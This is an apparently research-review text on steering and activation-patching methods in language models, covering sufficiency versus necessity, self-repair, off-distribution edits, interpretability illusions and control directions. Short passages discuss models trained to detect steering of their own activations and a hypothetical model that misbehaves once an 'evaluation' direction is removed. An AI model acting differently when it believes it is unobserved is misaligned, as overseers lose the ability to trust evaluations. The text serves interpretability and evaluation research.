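Swapping can test whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, by copying the activation from a prompt that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't. Copying in the other direction tests whether the original activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour.

The two tests, restoring a component and corrupting it, can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that takes its input from A and B. If C works only when both inputs are right, corrupting A breaks the behaviour but restoring A alone does nothing, so A is necessary but not sufficient. If C works when either input is right, A is sufficient but not necessary, because restoring it is enough, while corrupting it has no effect as B still carries the signal.

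Che and Li found both patterns in real models. They studied how often a model declines to answer because it doesn't know the person, film or place in the question. They matched questions about unknown names with questions about known ones and swapped the projections on a direction that separates the two kinds. Let $R_{ab}$ be the rate of declining on questions of kind $a$ with the projection taken from kind $b$, where 1 stands for unknown names and 0 for known ones. The normal difference is $R_{11}-R_{00}$, and the shares of it that the sufficiency test and the necessity test account for are

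$$s_{\text{suff}} = \frac{R_{01}-R_{00}}{R_{11}-R_{00}}, \qquad s_{\text{nec}} = \frac{R_{11}-R_{10}}{R_{11}-R_{00}}.$$

Llama 3.1 8B declined about 45 percentage points more often when the name was unknown. Replacing the projection for known names with the one for unknown names reproduced 89% of that difference, but the reverse swap eliminated only 7%. In Gemma 2 2B, the difference was 28 points, of which the first swap reproduced 27% and the reverse swap eliminated 61%. The feature would therefore have seemed important in Llama to a researcher who only added it, and in Gemma to one who only removed it.

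### Why removal can understate a feature's role

Other parts of the network may have carried the same information, which would explain Llama's result, though Che and Li did not establish that this is the cause. Such redundancy is common. An SAE may split one concept over several coordinates, so removing one leaves the others in place. The same information may also be present at several tokens, and later layers can retrieve it from any of them. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) give these two reasons for steering features instead of removing them in *Many Are My Names*, a study of how a model represents its assistant persona. In their preliminary check, removing a single feature rarely changed even a behaviour they knew was tied to it.

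The measured effect of removing a feature can depend on how many layers and tokens the removal covers. Che and Li found that refusals fell by 5 percentage points when they set a refusal direction to zero at one layer and one token, but by 45 points when they removed it at every layer and token. The first result alone would have suggested that refusal barely depends on the direction.

Later components can also offset a removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers removed one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite that work's estimate that the later layer offsets about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a component that adds 10 units to the right answer's score would appear to add only 3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation in several models, but described it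 as imperfect and noisy.

Ahmad and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, in which no backup takes over. Suppose a feature adds 10 to the score and a later component, responding to that feature, always subtracts 4. Removing the feature also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10. The later component seems to compensate for the loss, but it has only stopped subtracting. They tested this on true-or-false judgements in four models by weakening one or two important neurons in steps. A backup's contribution should stay flat until the signal is weak enough, then rise. Instead, the contributions of 68 of the 81 later components they examined changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those 68 worked against it.

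In this account, the fall of 6 correctly measures the feature's total effect but understates its direct contribution of 10. Duplicate carriers are a more serious problem, because removing any one of them may have no effect. A small effect from removal is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no role. Removing all the suspected carriers together is more informative but disturbs the network more.

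### Layer, tokens, sign and strength

The effect of an intervention may also depend on the layer where it is applied. Many later layers can process a change made early in the network, but they may also undo it, while few layers remain to process a change near the output. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) scored SAE features by how steadily the concept strengthened with the coefficient and how coherent the text remained. In Gemma 2 9B, the average score was 1.16 at an early layer, 4.20 at a middle one and 2.25 at a late one. The middle layer was also best in Llama 3.1 8B. Chou and colleagues found that middle-to-late layers worked best for changing the output language, so the best layer may depend on the behaviour.

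Researchers also differ on which tokens to change. Danilov and colleagues steered every token, whereas *CorrSteer* (2025) began at the last token of the prompt and continued through the generated text. Steering the prompt can change how the model interprets the request. Starting at the last prompt token leaves activations at earlier tokens unchanged, so later tokens can still attend to them.

A negative coefficient can push a feature past zero instead of just removing it. With a projection of 3, subtracting $5d$ gives −2. An SAE coordinate's strength can't be negative, so subtracting more than its current strength gives a state that the coordinate can't describe. Subtracting a feature may also produce a different behaviour instead of less of the same one. Danilov and colleagues found features that made text more vivid and literary when added but brought out the assistant persona when subtracted.

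The coefficient $\alpha$ means little by itself because activations differ in length between layers and models. A better measure is the size of the change relative to the activation:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert h'-h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

In the two-dimensional example, the activation has length 5, so adding $2d$ is a change of 40%. On an activation of length 50, it would be 4%. Removal is a change of 60% in the example, so an experimenter can use the same measure to check whether a removal and an addition were of similar size. The experimenter can also fix the relative size in advance. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this by adding $\alpha\lVert h\rVert d$ at each token, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses the signed coefficient to run the experiment and reports the relative strength next to it.

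Pushes of equal relative size can have different effects. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled its pushes by the typical length of the activations, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a two-billion-parameter model and 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients therefore produced pushes about 2.5 times larger at layer 24, where the outputs lost coherence. A push can also be measured against the feature's own range. Danilov and colleagues steered at twice a feature's peak activation in their data. Unlike $\rho$, this multiple measures how unusual the change was for that feature.

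### Adding and removing a language direction

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) added and removed the same directions, which makes the two operations easy to compare. The study covered about 1.32 million outputs from seven models in four families, with roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters. To find a direction for English and Chinese, Srivastav recorded activations on at least 10,000 pairs of translated sentences. At each layer, Srivastav used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to get 150 candidates and kept the one that best separated the languages.

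The formulas for adding and removing were

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta\,d \qquad\text{and}\qquad h' = h - \big((h-\mu)^\top d\big)\,d,$$

where $\Delta$ is the average distance between the two languages along $d$ and $\mu$ is the mean activation over both. With $\alpha=1$, adding moves an average activation of one language to the average of the other. The main experiments changed the last token of the prompt and every generated token, with greedy decoding. For Qwen 3.5-2B, a model with 24 layers, the share of Chinese characters in the output was as follows:

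| Prompts | Intervention | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---:|
| English | None | almost 0% |
| English | Add towards Chinese, layer 18, α = 5 | 99.4% |
| Chinese | None | 89.0% |
| Chinese | Add towards English, layer 18, α = 2 | 0.3% |
| Chinese | Remove, early and middle layers | close to 89% |
| Chinese | Remove, layer 24 | 17.6% |

A random vector of the same length as the push towards Chinese gave only 2.7%. In each of the four larger models that Srivastav tested at every layer, at least one combination of layer and strength gave complete control in both directions. The layers that worked best varied. Adding enough of the direction therefore changes the language in all these models.

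Steering sometimes damaged other parts of the answer. On 200 science questions, moderate steering made Qwen 3.5-2B reason in Chinese 98% of the time, but its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 80.5%. Most of the loss came from 26 answers in an invalid format, and stronger steering produced no valid answers.

Srivastav also used $\rho$ to compare the direction with one from contrastive activation addition, a difference-of-means method. The two vectors had very different lengths, so their raw coefficients were not comparable. At matched relative sizes, Srivastav's direction switched English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.2% for the other method, and Chinese to English in 47.5%, compared with 25.2%.

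The removal results are harder to interpret. Removing the direction at early and middle layers had almost no effect, which is consistent with a network that carries language in several places and can recover it later. Removing it at the final layer, where no later layers can recover it, eliminated most of the Chinese. Srivastav interprets this as the model defaulting to English, and does not claim that the direction is strictly necessary. English was also generally easier to steer towards. In Qwen 3.5-9B, 82.5% of the outputs steered towards English were successful and not badly repetitive, compared with 6.6% of those steered towards Chinese.

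The fall to 17.6% may also be partly an effect of steering towards English. The translated pairs contain equal numbers of English and Chinese sentences, so $\mu$ lies halfway between the two languages along $d$. The formula for removal therefore moves an average Chinese activation halfway to English, exactly as adding towards English with $\alpha=0.5$ would. A push of that size can be enough at the final layer, where it turned an English answer into Chinese in one of Srivastav's printed examples. Removing the direction on English prompts would help to separate the explanations. If the model falls back on English, those answers would stay in English, but a half-step towards Chinese might not leave them in English.

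## When an intervention puts the network in an abnormal state

Steering gives the later layers of a network an activation that the network did not compute from the prompt. Those layers were trained on activations computed from text, and the edited one may be unlike any of them, which researchers call off-distribution. If the output then changes, the edit caused the change, but perhaps through a process that never runs on ordinary inputs. That may not matter to a developer who only wants to control the output, but a researcher who wants to know what the feature normally does has to rule it out.

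### Why edited activations can leave the normal range

Suppose that on one kind of input, an activation made up of two numbers always stays within 5 units of the point (10, 10). One prompt gives (15, 10) and another gives (10, 15), both exactly 5 units away. Copying the first number from the first prompt into the second gives (15, 15). Each number is within its usual range, but the point is about 7.07 units from (10, 10), so the network never produces it on these inputs.

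Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this for any disc. Let $c$ be the centre and $r$ the radius, and let the two activations be $c+u$ and $c+v$. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives a point whose squared distance from the centre is

$$u_1^2 + v_2^2,$$

which is outside the disc whenever it exceeds $r^2$. The worst case is $u=(r,0)$ and $v=(0,r)$, where the distance is $r\sqrt{2}$.

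Swapping coordinates between normal activations is sure to produce a normal activation only if every combination of individually normal values is normal. Each value in such a combination occurs in some normal activation, so copying the values one at a time into a normal activation builds the whole combination. If every copy leaves the activation normal, the combination must be normal too. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains every such combination. Activations with correlated coordinates don't fill a box, so swapping their coordinates can produce an abnormal activation.

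The proof shows that some swaps must produce activations outside the normal set, but not how often or how far outside. Grant and colleagues therefore measured three common interventions in language models. They added a difference of means, replaced activations with their SAE reconstructions, and swapped subspaces found by distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS trains a subspace until swapping it between prompts produces the outputs that a hypothesis predicts. They compared edited and ordinary activations using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other. For all three interventions, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of ordinary activations. The SAE test changed no feature, so its shift came only from the reconstruction error described earlier.

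### When an abnormal activation matters

An abnormal activation can be harmless. If the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$ and the edit adds a vector $v$ with $Wv=0$, then

$$W(h+v) = Wh + Wv = Wh,$$

and nothing later in the network can depend on the edit. In the digit-adding network described earlier, overwriting the idle unit with 100 creates a state that no input produces, yet the output stays the same. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to everything after the edited layer: a change is harmless to claims about the output if adding it leaves the output the same on all the activations of interest. It may still affect a layer in between, and so mislead someone studying that layer.

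An edit can also produce the expected output through a part of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues construct an example with four input values and three hidden units,

$$a_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),$$

$$a_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5), \qquad a_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

The network chooses class A if the units add up to more than zero. Class A has two ordinary activations and class B has two. The difference between their means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to each class B activation gives the last two rows:

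| Activation | Values | Hidden units | Sum |
|---|---|---|---:|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, first, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, second, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Steering changes the output to A for both B activations, so the test succeeds perfectly if we look only at outputs. But in the first case, the whole effect comes from the third unit, which is never active on an ordinary input of either class.

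Grant and colleagues then move the first steered activation to the nearest point between the two ordinary A activations. The third unit becomes inactive and the network no longer chooses A. They take this as confirmation that the effect came from the abnormal state. However, the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A activations, and the network doesn't classify this average as A. An average of ordinary activations can itself be abnormal, so keeping an edited activation between ordinary ones doesn't guarantee that it is normal.

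An abnormal state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a separate context value can push the decision towards a third class, C. A context value of 0.9 is never enough to produce C on ordinary activations, but any value above 0.75 is enough on the first steered activation. A researcher who tested only lower values would report that steering produces class A and would miss that it can also lead to C.

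### Training interventions to stay closer to normal

To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues add a second objective to DAS. For each swap, they determine which values the edited activation $\hat{h}$ is supposed to encode, collect ordinary activations that encode those values, and average them to get a target $h_{\text{CL}}$. Training then penalises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{\text{CL}}),$$

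multiplied by a weight, alongside the usual penalty for wrong outputs. In a seven-billion-parameter Llama-based model, small weights brought the edited activations closer to ordinary ones without making the swaps less accurate.

In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the penalty used on its own reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 along the two dimensions that determined the class, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting subspaces also worked better on classes absent from training. Over 30 training runs, differences in distance explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on those classes, although this result comes from one small, simple setting.

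The penalty reduces all departures from normal, harmless or not, and a small departure can still activate an unused pathway. The penalty also needs labelled examples of what the edited activation should encode. These exist for a swap between two prompts, but there may be no ordinary examples that match a steering vector applied at several times a feature's usual strength. Because the target is an average, it can also have the same defect as the average in the four-number example.

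### A direction that works although the network may not use it

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how a swap can succeed by combining two directions that have no effect separately. In their smallest example, a network copies its input $x$ by computing three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and summing them with weights 0, 2 and 1. The first value varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. The third passes the input to the output.

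We now run the network on 1 and swap in a value from a run on 5, along the direction halfway between the first two coordinates, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. The output would also be 5 if the direction carried the input, but the network still carries the input to the output only through the third coordinate, which the swap left at 1. The difference between the two inputs came from the disconnected coordinate, and the swap wrote half of it into the dormant one.

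The conditions for this are common in transformers. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP computes 3,072 values and compresses them to 768 before adding them to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the larger space are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the direction that tells the model which name comes first in sentences like the one about Mary and John. They measured how much of the score gap between the right and wrong names each swap removed, where more than 100% means that the wrong name is ahead on average:

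| What they swapped | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, the disconnected part was defined as the part that three important attention heads cannot read. The residual-stream direction keeps its effect in every version of the test. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when a component that cannot influence anything is removed from it, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly helps the right answer.

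Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that removing the disconnected part can make even a sound direction look bad. In the copying network, the third coordinate alone carries the signal. Moving along (0, −1, 2) doesn't change the output, so part of the third coordinate's own direction also counts as disconnected. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

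That result depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Rescaling the vector to length 1 removes the loss, because a swap along the rescaled vector gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does this rescaling, but they expect it to make the loss even larger. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the test doesn't distinguish the two in this network. The example therefore doesn't show whether the test works in a larger network.

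Wu and colleagues' objections to the GPT-2 experiment are stronger. The MLP swap changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that the score gap can halve without any change in behaviour, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended using the score gap because several components usually contribute to one signal, so three components that each had this effect could together change the answer.

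The two groups agree on where the model stores the information. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS, swaps gave the predicted answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about what to call the MLP direction. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel, which a swap along one direction would separate. They consider this unlikely, partly because they could find such directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. That is a good reason for doubt, since random weights can't have learned anything about names. Either way, a swap along a direction can change the output even though the component containing it normally contributes almost nothing.

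### A feature whose effect changes with the coefficient

The size of an edit can change the kind of behaviour it produces as well as the amount. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) varied the coefficient while steering with single features, sets of three features and random directions. Their main model was Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. They labelled one SAE feature an AI self-disclaimer because it was most active on text such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model eight questions about its nature, such as "Are you sentient?", 12 times each at five coefficients.

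| Coefficient | Outputs with a disclaimer | Outputs flagged as broken | Word diversity relative to unsteered |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1.00 |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 |
| +1000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 |

Adding and subtracting the feature both made disclaimers rarer. If the label described the feature's effect, adding it should have made them more common. At +500 the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Contemplative words rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100. An experimenter who tried only −500 would have seen a modest fall in disclaimers and accepted the label.

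The coefficient of 500 is about a third of the average activation length on the prompts (1,577), but about 60% of the average on generated text (about 840).

Much of the contemplative text was repetitive. Only 12 of the 96 outputs at +500 had varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 of the 96 unsteered ones. The change of voice is clearer in Gemma 2 2B, where subtracting a similar feature with a coefficient of 200 raised the share of outputs written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%, with word diversity at 98% of normal. The disclaimer still appeared in 61.1% of these outputs, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the new voice as replacing it.

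A curve that rises and then falls does not by itself show a change of this kind. For another Qwen feature, labelled "metaphysical questions", the share of outputs with philosophical vocabulary fell from 51.4% at +500 to 1.4% at +1000, but 88.9% of outputs at +1000 were broken. For a third feature, labelled "humans creating art", the same measure rose from 0% at −1000 to 98.6% at +500, which is consistent with a simple account.

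Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also screened the 50 features that best distinguished the model's typical introspective answers from its other text, using a rule fixed in advance. The rule flagged one feature, whose steered outputs were words separated by commas, and missed the disclaimer feature. They do not estimate how common such changes are because of these results and because Qwen's text usually deteriorates before a feature is steered strongly enough to change its voice.

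### Word diversity and broken text

The detector used for the "broken" column flags outputs under 20 characters, a word repeated at least six times in a row, and a run of at least 21 identical characters. It misses text that repeats longer phrases. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added a measure of diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number, and compared it with unsteered answers to the same prompts. In one condition, diversity was 35% of the unsteered level and every output repeated phrases or had a very small vocabulary, yet the detector flagged none of them.

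Another common check measures how probable the steered text is according to the unsteered model. The check failed here because repetitive text is easy to predict. The comma-separated words scored only about 1.3 times worse than normal, while the contemplative voice scored 6.8 times worse. A researcher who discarded improbable outputs would therefore keep the broken text and remove the change of voice.

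Steering doesn't always reduce word diversity. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Llama 3.1 8B towards its own stock way of describing AI, that vocabulary appeared in 50–80% of answers about recipes, engines and tyres, but word diversity was 1.09 times normal. A later section covers how to label broken outputs.

### Suppressing three features together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen next combined the disclaimer feature with two others, labelled philosophy of mind and wonder. The three directions were nearly at right angles to each other. Subtracting the philosophy feature alone with a coefficient of 500 left answers about tomato soup, car engines and flat tyres intact. Subtracting all three with that coefficient produced text formatted like an answer but with little content, such as a recipe headed "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" that listed its difficulty as "Beginner (Vc. 100+)".

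However, the combined push was larger. The three directions, each of length 1, add up to a vector of length 1.91 here, so a joint coefficient of 500 moves the activation about as far as a coefficient of 955 on a single direction. A fairer comparison would use interventions that distort the activation equally, as measured by how much longer it becomes and by its cosine with the original, which is 1 if the two point the same way.

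| Intervention | Length relative to original | Cosine with original | Outputs with placeholder codes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three features, −500 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| Philosophy feature, −1000 | 1.57 | 0.64 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| 50 random directions, −1000 | 1.58 | 0.64 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |

The 95% confidence intervals are 4.8–18.7% for the three features and 0.11–0.54% for the random directions. All seven flagged outputs from the joint condition contained invented codes or other empty filler. Of the six from random directions, five were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)", and one was borderline. Four of the seven came from the soup prompt, but the difference holds within that prompt too, where 4 of 12 outputs from the joint condition were flagged, compared with 2 of 400 from random directions. Interventions that distort the network equally can therefore have different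 effects.

The general detector flagged 4.2% of the joint outputs and 8.5% of the random ones, so this doesn't show that the features did more damage overall. The placeholder detector looks for capital-letter codes and strings like "Vc. 100+", which closely resemble the joint outputs, so it would miss other kinds of damage. Five other sets of three features, matched for size, produced no placeholders in 360 outputs, but the general detector flagged between 8.3% and 54.2% of their outputs. The placeholder pattern therefore seems specific to the original three features, although other sets also damaged the output.

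Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features are jointly necessary for what they call grounded composition, which means filling a fluent text with meaningful content. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion well. They chose the features for being more active on introspective answers than on recipes and similar text, so the features were probably barely active on a soup recipe before the intervention. Subtracting a fixed vector would then push the activation well below zero along these directions. The broken recipes show what happens in that unusual state. Setting the three features to zero would better test whether recipes need them.

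Part of the joint effect also disappeared in Llama when the pushes were matched for size. At a coefficient of −10, pushing the three features together broke 5 of 24 answers to everyday questions, while pushing a single feature broke none. When the single push was as large as the joint one, it broke 3 of 24, a difference that could easily be chance. Random pushes of that size broke none of 120. The difference between features and random directions therefore carried over to Llama, but the three features may have broken more answers than one mostly because the joint push was larger.

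### Models that detect steering

A steered model might also behave differently because it detects the intervention. Suppose a researcher adds a feature that represents being tested, and the model becomes more careful. The change might come from what the feature represents or from the model's reaction to a disturbance in its own activations, and the outputs could look the same in either case.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open-weight models to report whether an experimenter had added a concept vector and to name the concept. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the added vectors and named 71.2% of the concepts, and no model gave a false alarm on unsteered runs. Before this training, no model detected more than 8.1%. They also cite earlier work by Lindsey (2025), which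 found such reports unreliable in Claude models without special training.

Detection depended on the vector's strength and direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was close to zero at coefficients below 1 but exceeded 90% at 2. The trained model correctly rejected random noise of equal size 94% of the time, and it detected almost none of the concept vectors that pointed in very different directions from the training vectors. It had learned to recognise a particular family of vectors, so its success doesn't show that it would recognise abnormal states in general.

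The trained models' ability to detect steering did not make them more resistant to it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the success rate rose after training in all five models tested, from 14.1% to 39.6% in Gemma 2 9B. This was partly because strong steering often made the untrained models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. So far, detection is a possible confound to check for rather than an established explanation of known steering results. The detection rates without training come from older models, and newer ones may detect steering more often.

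### Checks before interpreting an effect

The most useful first check is to sweep the coefficient across both signs, starting with pushes small enough to leave most outputs unchanged. At each strength, the experimenter should read some outputs and record the behaviour, the word diversity and the size of the push relative to the activation. An effect that grows steadily while the text remains normal is easier to attribute to the feature than one that appears only just before the text breaks down. When comparing two directions, or one direction with a set of directions, the experimenter should use strengths that cause equal distortion.

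The experimenter needs to measure separately how far the edited activation is from normal ones. Grant and colleagues suggest finding the ordinary activations nearest to it and fitting a flat surface to them. If these ordinary activations lie along the line where both coordinates are equal and the edit produces (6, 2), the nearest point on the line is (4, 4) and the abnormal part is (2, −2). The experimenter can compare the length of that part with the distance from the surface to ordinary activations left out of the fit, then add (2, −2) to many ordinary activations. If the outputs change, the abnormal part could account for some of the steering effect. If they don't, it is probably harmless on those inputs, though it may still matter in other contexts.

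In a small network, or a few layers of a large one, the experimenter can also list the units that become active under steering but never on ordinary prompts that produce the same behaviour. For a direction inside an MLP, the experimenter can remove the part that the next matrix maps to zero, and also swap the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream instead, because everything earlier layers pass on at that token goes through it.

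The experimenter can test whether a model detects steering by asking it whether it notices anything unusual, mixing steered runs with unsteered ones and with random pushes of equal size. A model that reports steering only when it is present may be reacting to it. A denial is weaker evidence, because a model could respond to the disturbance without being able to report it. Repeating the main experiment with steering too weak to produce these reports would show whether the effect depends on them.

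## Control directions and what they rule out

If two experimental conditions differ only in a steering vector, a reliable difference in their outputs shows that the vector had an effect, but not that the effect comes from what the vector supposedly represents. Suppose a researcher subtracts a vector labelled "this is an evaluation" and the model starts to misbehave. The model may no longer recognise the test. But a change of the same size in some other direction might have had the same effect, or the vector might also contain something else, such as a formal tone, that happened to distinguish the sentences it came from.

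To separate these explanations, researchers repeat the run with control directions, which are other vectors applied in the same way. If $v$ is the tested vector, $w$ a control and 0 no push at all, the difference between the two average treatment effects is

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[Y(v)]-\mathbb{E}[Y(0)]\big)-\big(\mathbb{E}[Y(w)]-\mathbb{E}[Y(0)]\big)=\mathbb{E}[Y(v)]-\mathbb{E}[Y(w)].$$

If a behaviour appears in 20% of unsteered outputs, 35% of outputs steered with the control vector and 40% of outputs steered with the tested vector, the tested vector raises the rate by 20 percentage points. The control raises it by 15, so the tested vector's effect is only 5 points larger.

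One control direction is rarely enough, because controls differ in their effects, and an average can hide those differences. If one control raises a rate by 30 points and another lowers it by 30, their average effect is zero. A tested vector with an effect of 20 points would look unusual next to that average, even though both controls changed the rate more.

### Four kinds of control

The simplest control is a vector of random numbers, scaled to the tested vector's length. A stricter version draws the random vector from the few directions along which the network's activations vary most. If the tested vector comes from subtracting activations between pairs of contrasting sentences, researchers can build a control the same way from sentences about something irrelevant. They can also keep the original pairs and reverse the subtraction in a random half of them, so that the intended contrast mostly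 cancels out.

| Control | What a larger effect than the controls' rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal length | Almost any push of this length would do as much | The vector works because it lies where activations normally vary |
| Random vector within the space of common activations | Any push along the main directions of variation would do as much | Some other feature in that space causes the effect |
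| Vector from unrelated sentences | The difference between any two similar sentences would do as much | The tested sentences differ in more than the intended concept |
| Same pairs with shuffled signs | The pairs' content matters, but not which sentence counts as positive | The pairs differ consistently in a second way |

None of these four kinds of control rules out a second consistent difference within the tested pairs. If every sentence about evaluation is also more formal than its partner, the tested vector includes formality too, and the controls lack that consistent contrast. If the tested vector then has a larger effect than every control, formality could explain the result as well as evaluation could.

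### Why random vectors are nearly perpendicular to the tested one

Take a tested vector of length 1 and turn the axes so that it becomes $(1,0,\dots,0)$. Its cosine with a random vector $w$ of length 1 is then just $w_1$, the first coordinate of $w$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so

$$\mathbb{E}[w_1^2]=\frac{1}{d},\qquad \text{and } w_1 \text{ has a standard deviation of } \frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

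The root-mean-square cosine similarity between a random vector and the tested one is 1/√d in d dimensions. In two dimensions that is 0.71, so random vectors often point in roughly the same direction as the tested one. In the 5,120-dimensional residual stream of Qwen3-14B, it is 0.014, so a random control is nearly orthogonal to the tested vector and to any other particular feature. Comparison with a random control is therefore a weak test, because a larger effect only shows that the tested vector does better than directions that mostly miss everything of interest.

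### SteerCheck's comparison of controls

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) built a difference-of-means vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with a user at the expense of the truth). They added it at layer 28 and measured the change in the logit difference between two answers on 128 items. They repeated this with 320 random vectors, 320 vectors from the eight main directions of variation, and 320 with shuffled signs. They scaled each vector separately so that all of them changed the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts by about the same amount.

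The tested vector had an average effect of 4.23. The controls compared as follows:

| Control | 95th percentile of effects | Larger effect than the tested vector | Adjusted p-value | Standard deviation of cosine with the tested vector | Cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
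| Shuffled signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

Each p-value is calculated by counting the controls with larger effects than the vector's. With four among 320 controls, the p-value is $(1+4)/(320+1)=0.016$. With none, it is $1/321=0.003$, which rises to 0.009 after correcting for three comparisons. Luo and colleagues had set the threshold at 0.01 in advance, so when judged by average effect, the vector passed against the first two kinds of control and failed against the third.

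The random vectors had an average effect of 1.12, more than a quarter of the tested vector's 4.23. A random vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so an effect that simply reversed with the vector would average out to zero. The 1.12 must therefore come from the disturbance itself, and anyone who compared only steered with unsteered outputs would have attributed it to the concept. Direction also mattered, because reversing the tested vector changed its effect to −3.90.

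### Near copies of the tested vector

The vectors with shuffled signs often closely resembled the tested vector. Their cosines with it had a standard deviation of 0.577, the same as for random vectors in only three dimensions. The four that had a larger effect than the tested vector had cosines with it between 0.80 and 0.93.

A case with two pairs shows how this happens. Suppose the differences between the paired activations are $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, so that the tested vector is their mean, $(3,0)$. There are four ways to assign the signs:

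- Keeping both gives $(3,0)$.
- Reversing both gives $(-3,0)$.
- Reversing only one gives $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$.

Control directions can be made by randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference vector and then summing. With two pairs, half of the possible controls are the tested vector or its exact opposite. Exact copies become rare with more pairs, but close copies can remain common if the differences all point mostly along the same line, because a sum with random signs tends to stay near that line.

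If $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$ and $u$ is the tested direction with length 1, Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly

$$A=\frac{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_i\,(d_i^\top u)^2}}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert^2}}.$$

The formula doesn't include the number of pairs, because adding pairs shrinks the shuffled vector's component along $u$ and its total length at the same rate. Here $A$ was 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. The standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92 across 21 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, all from two related series of Qwen models.

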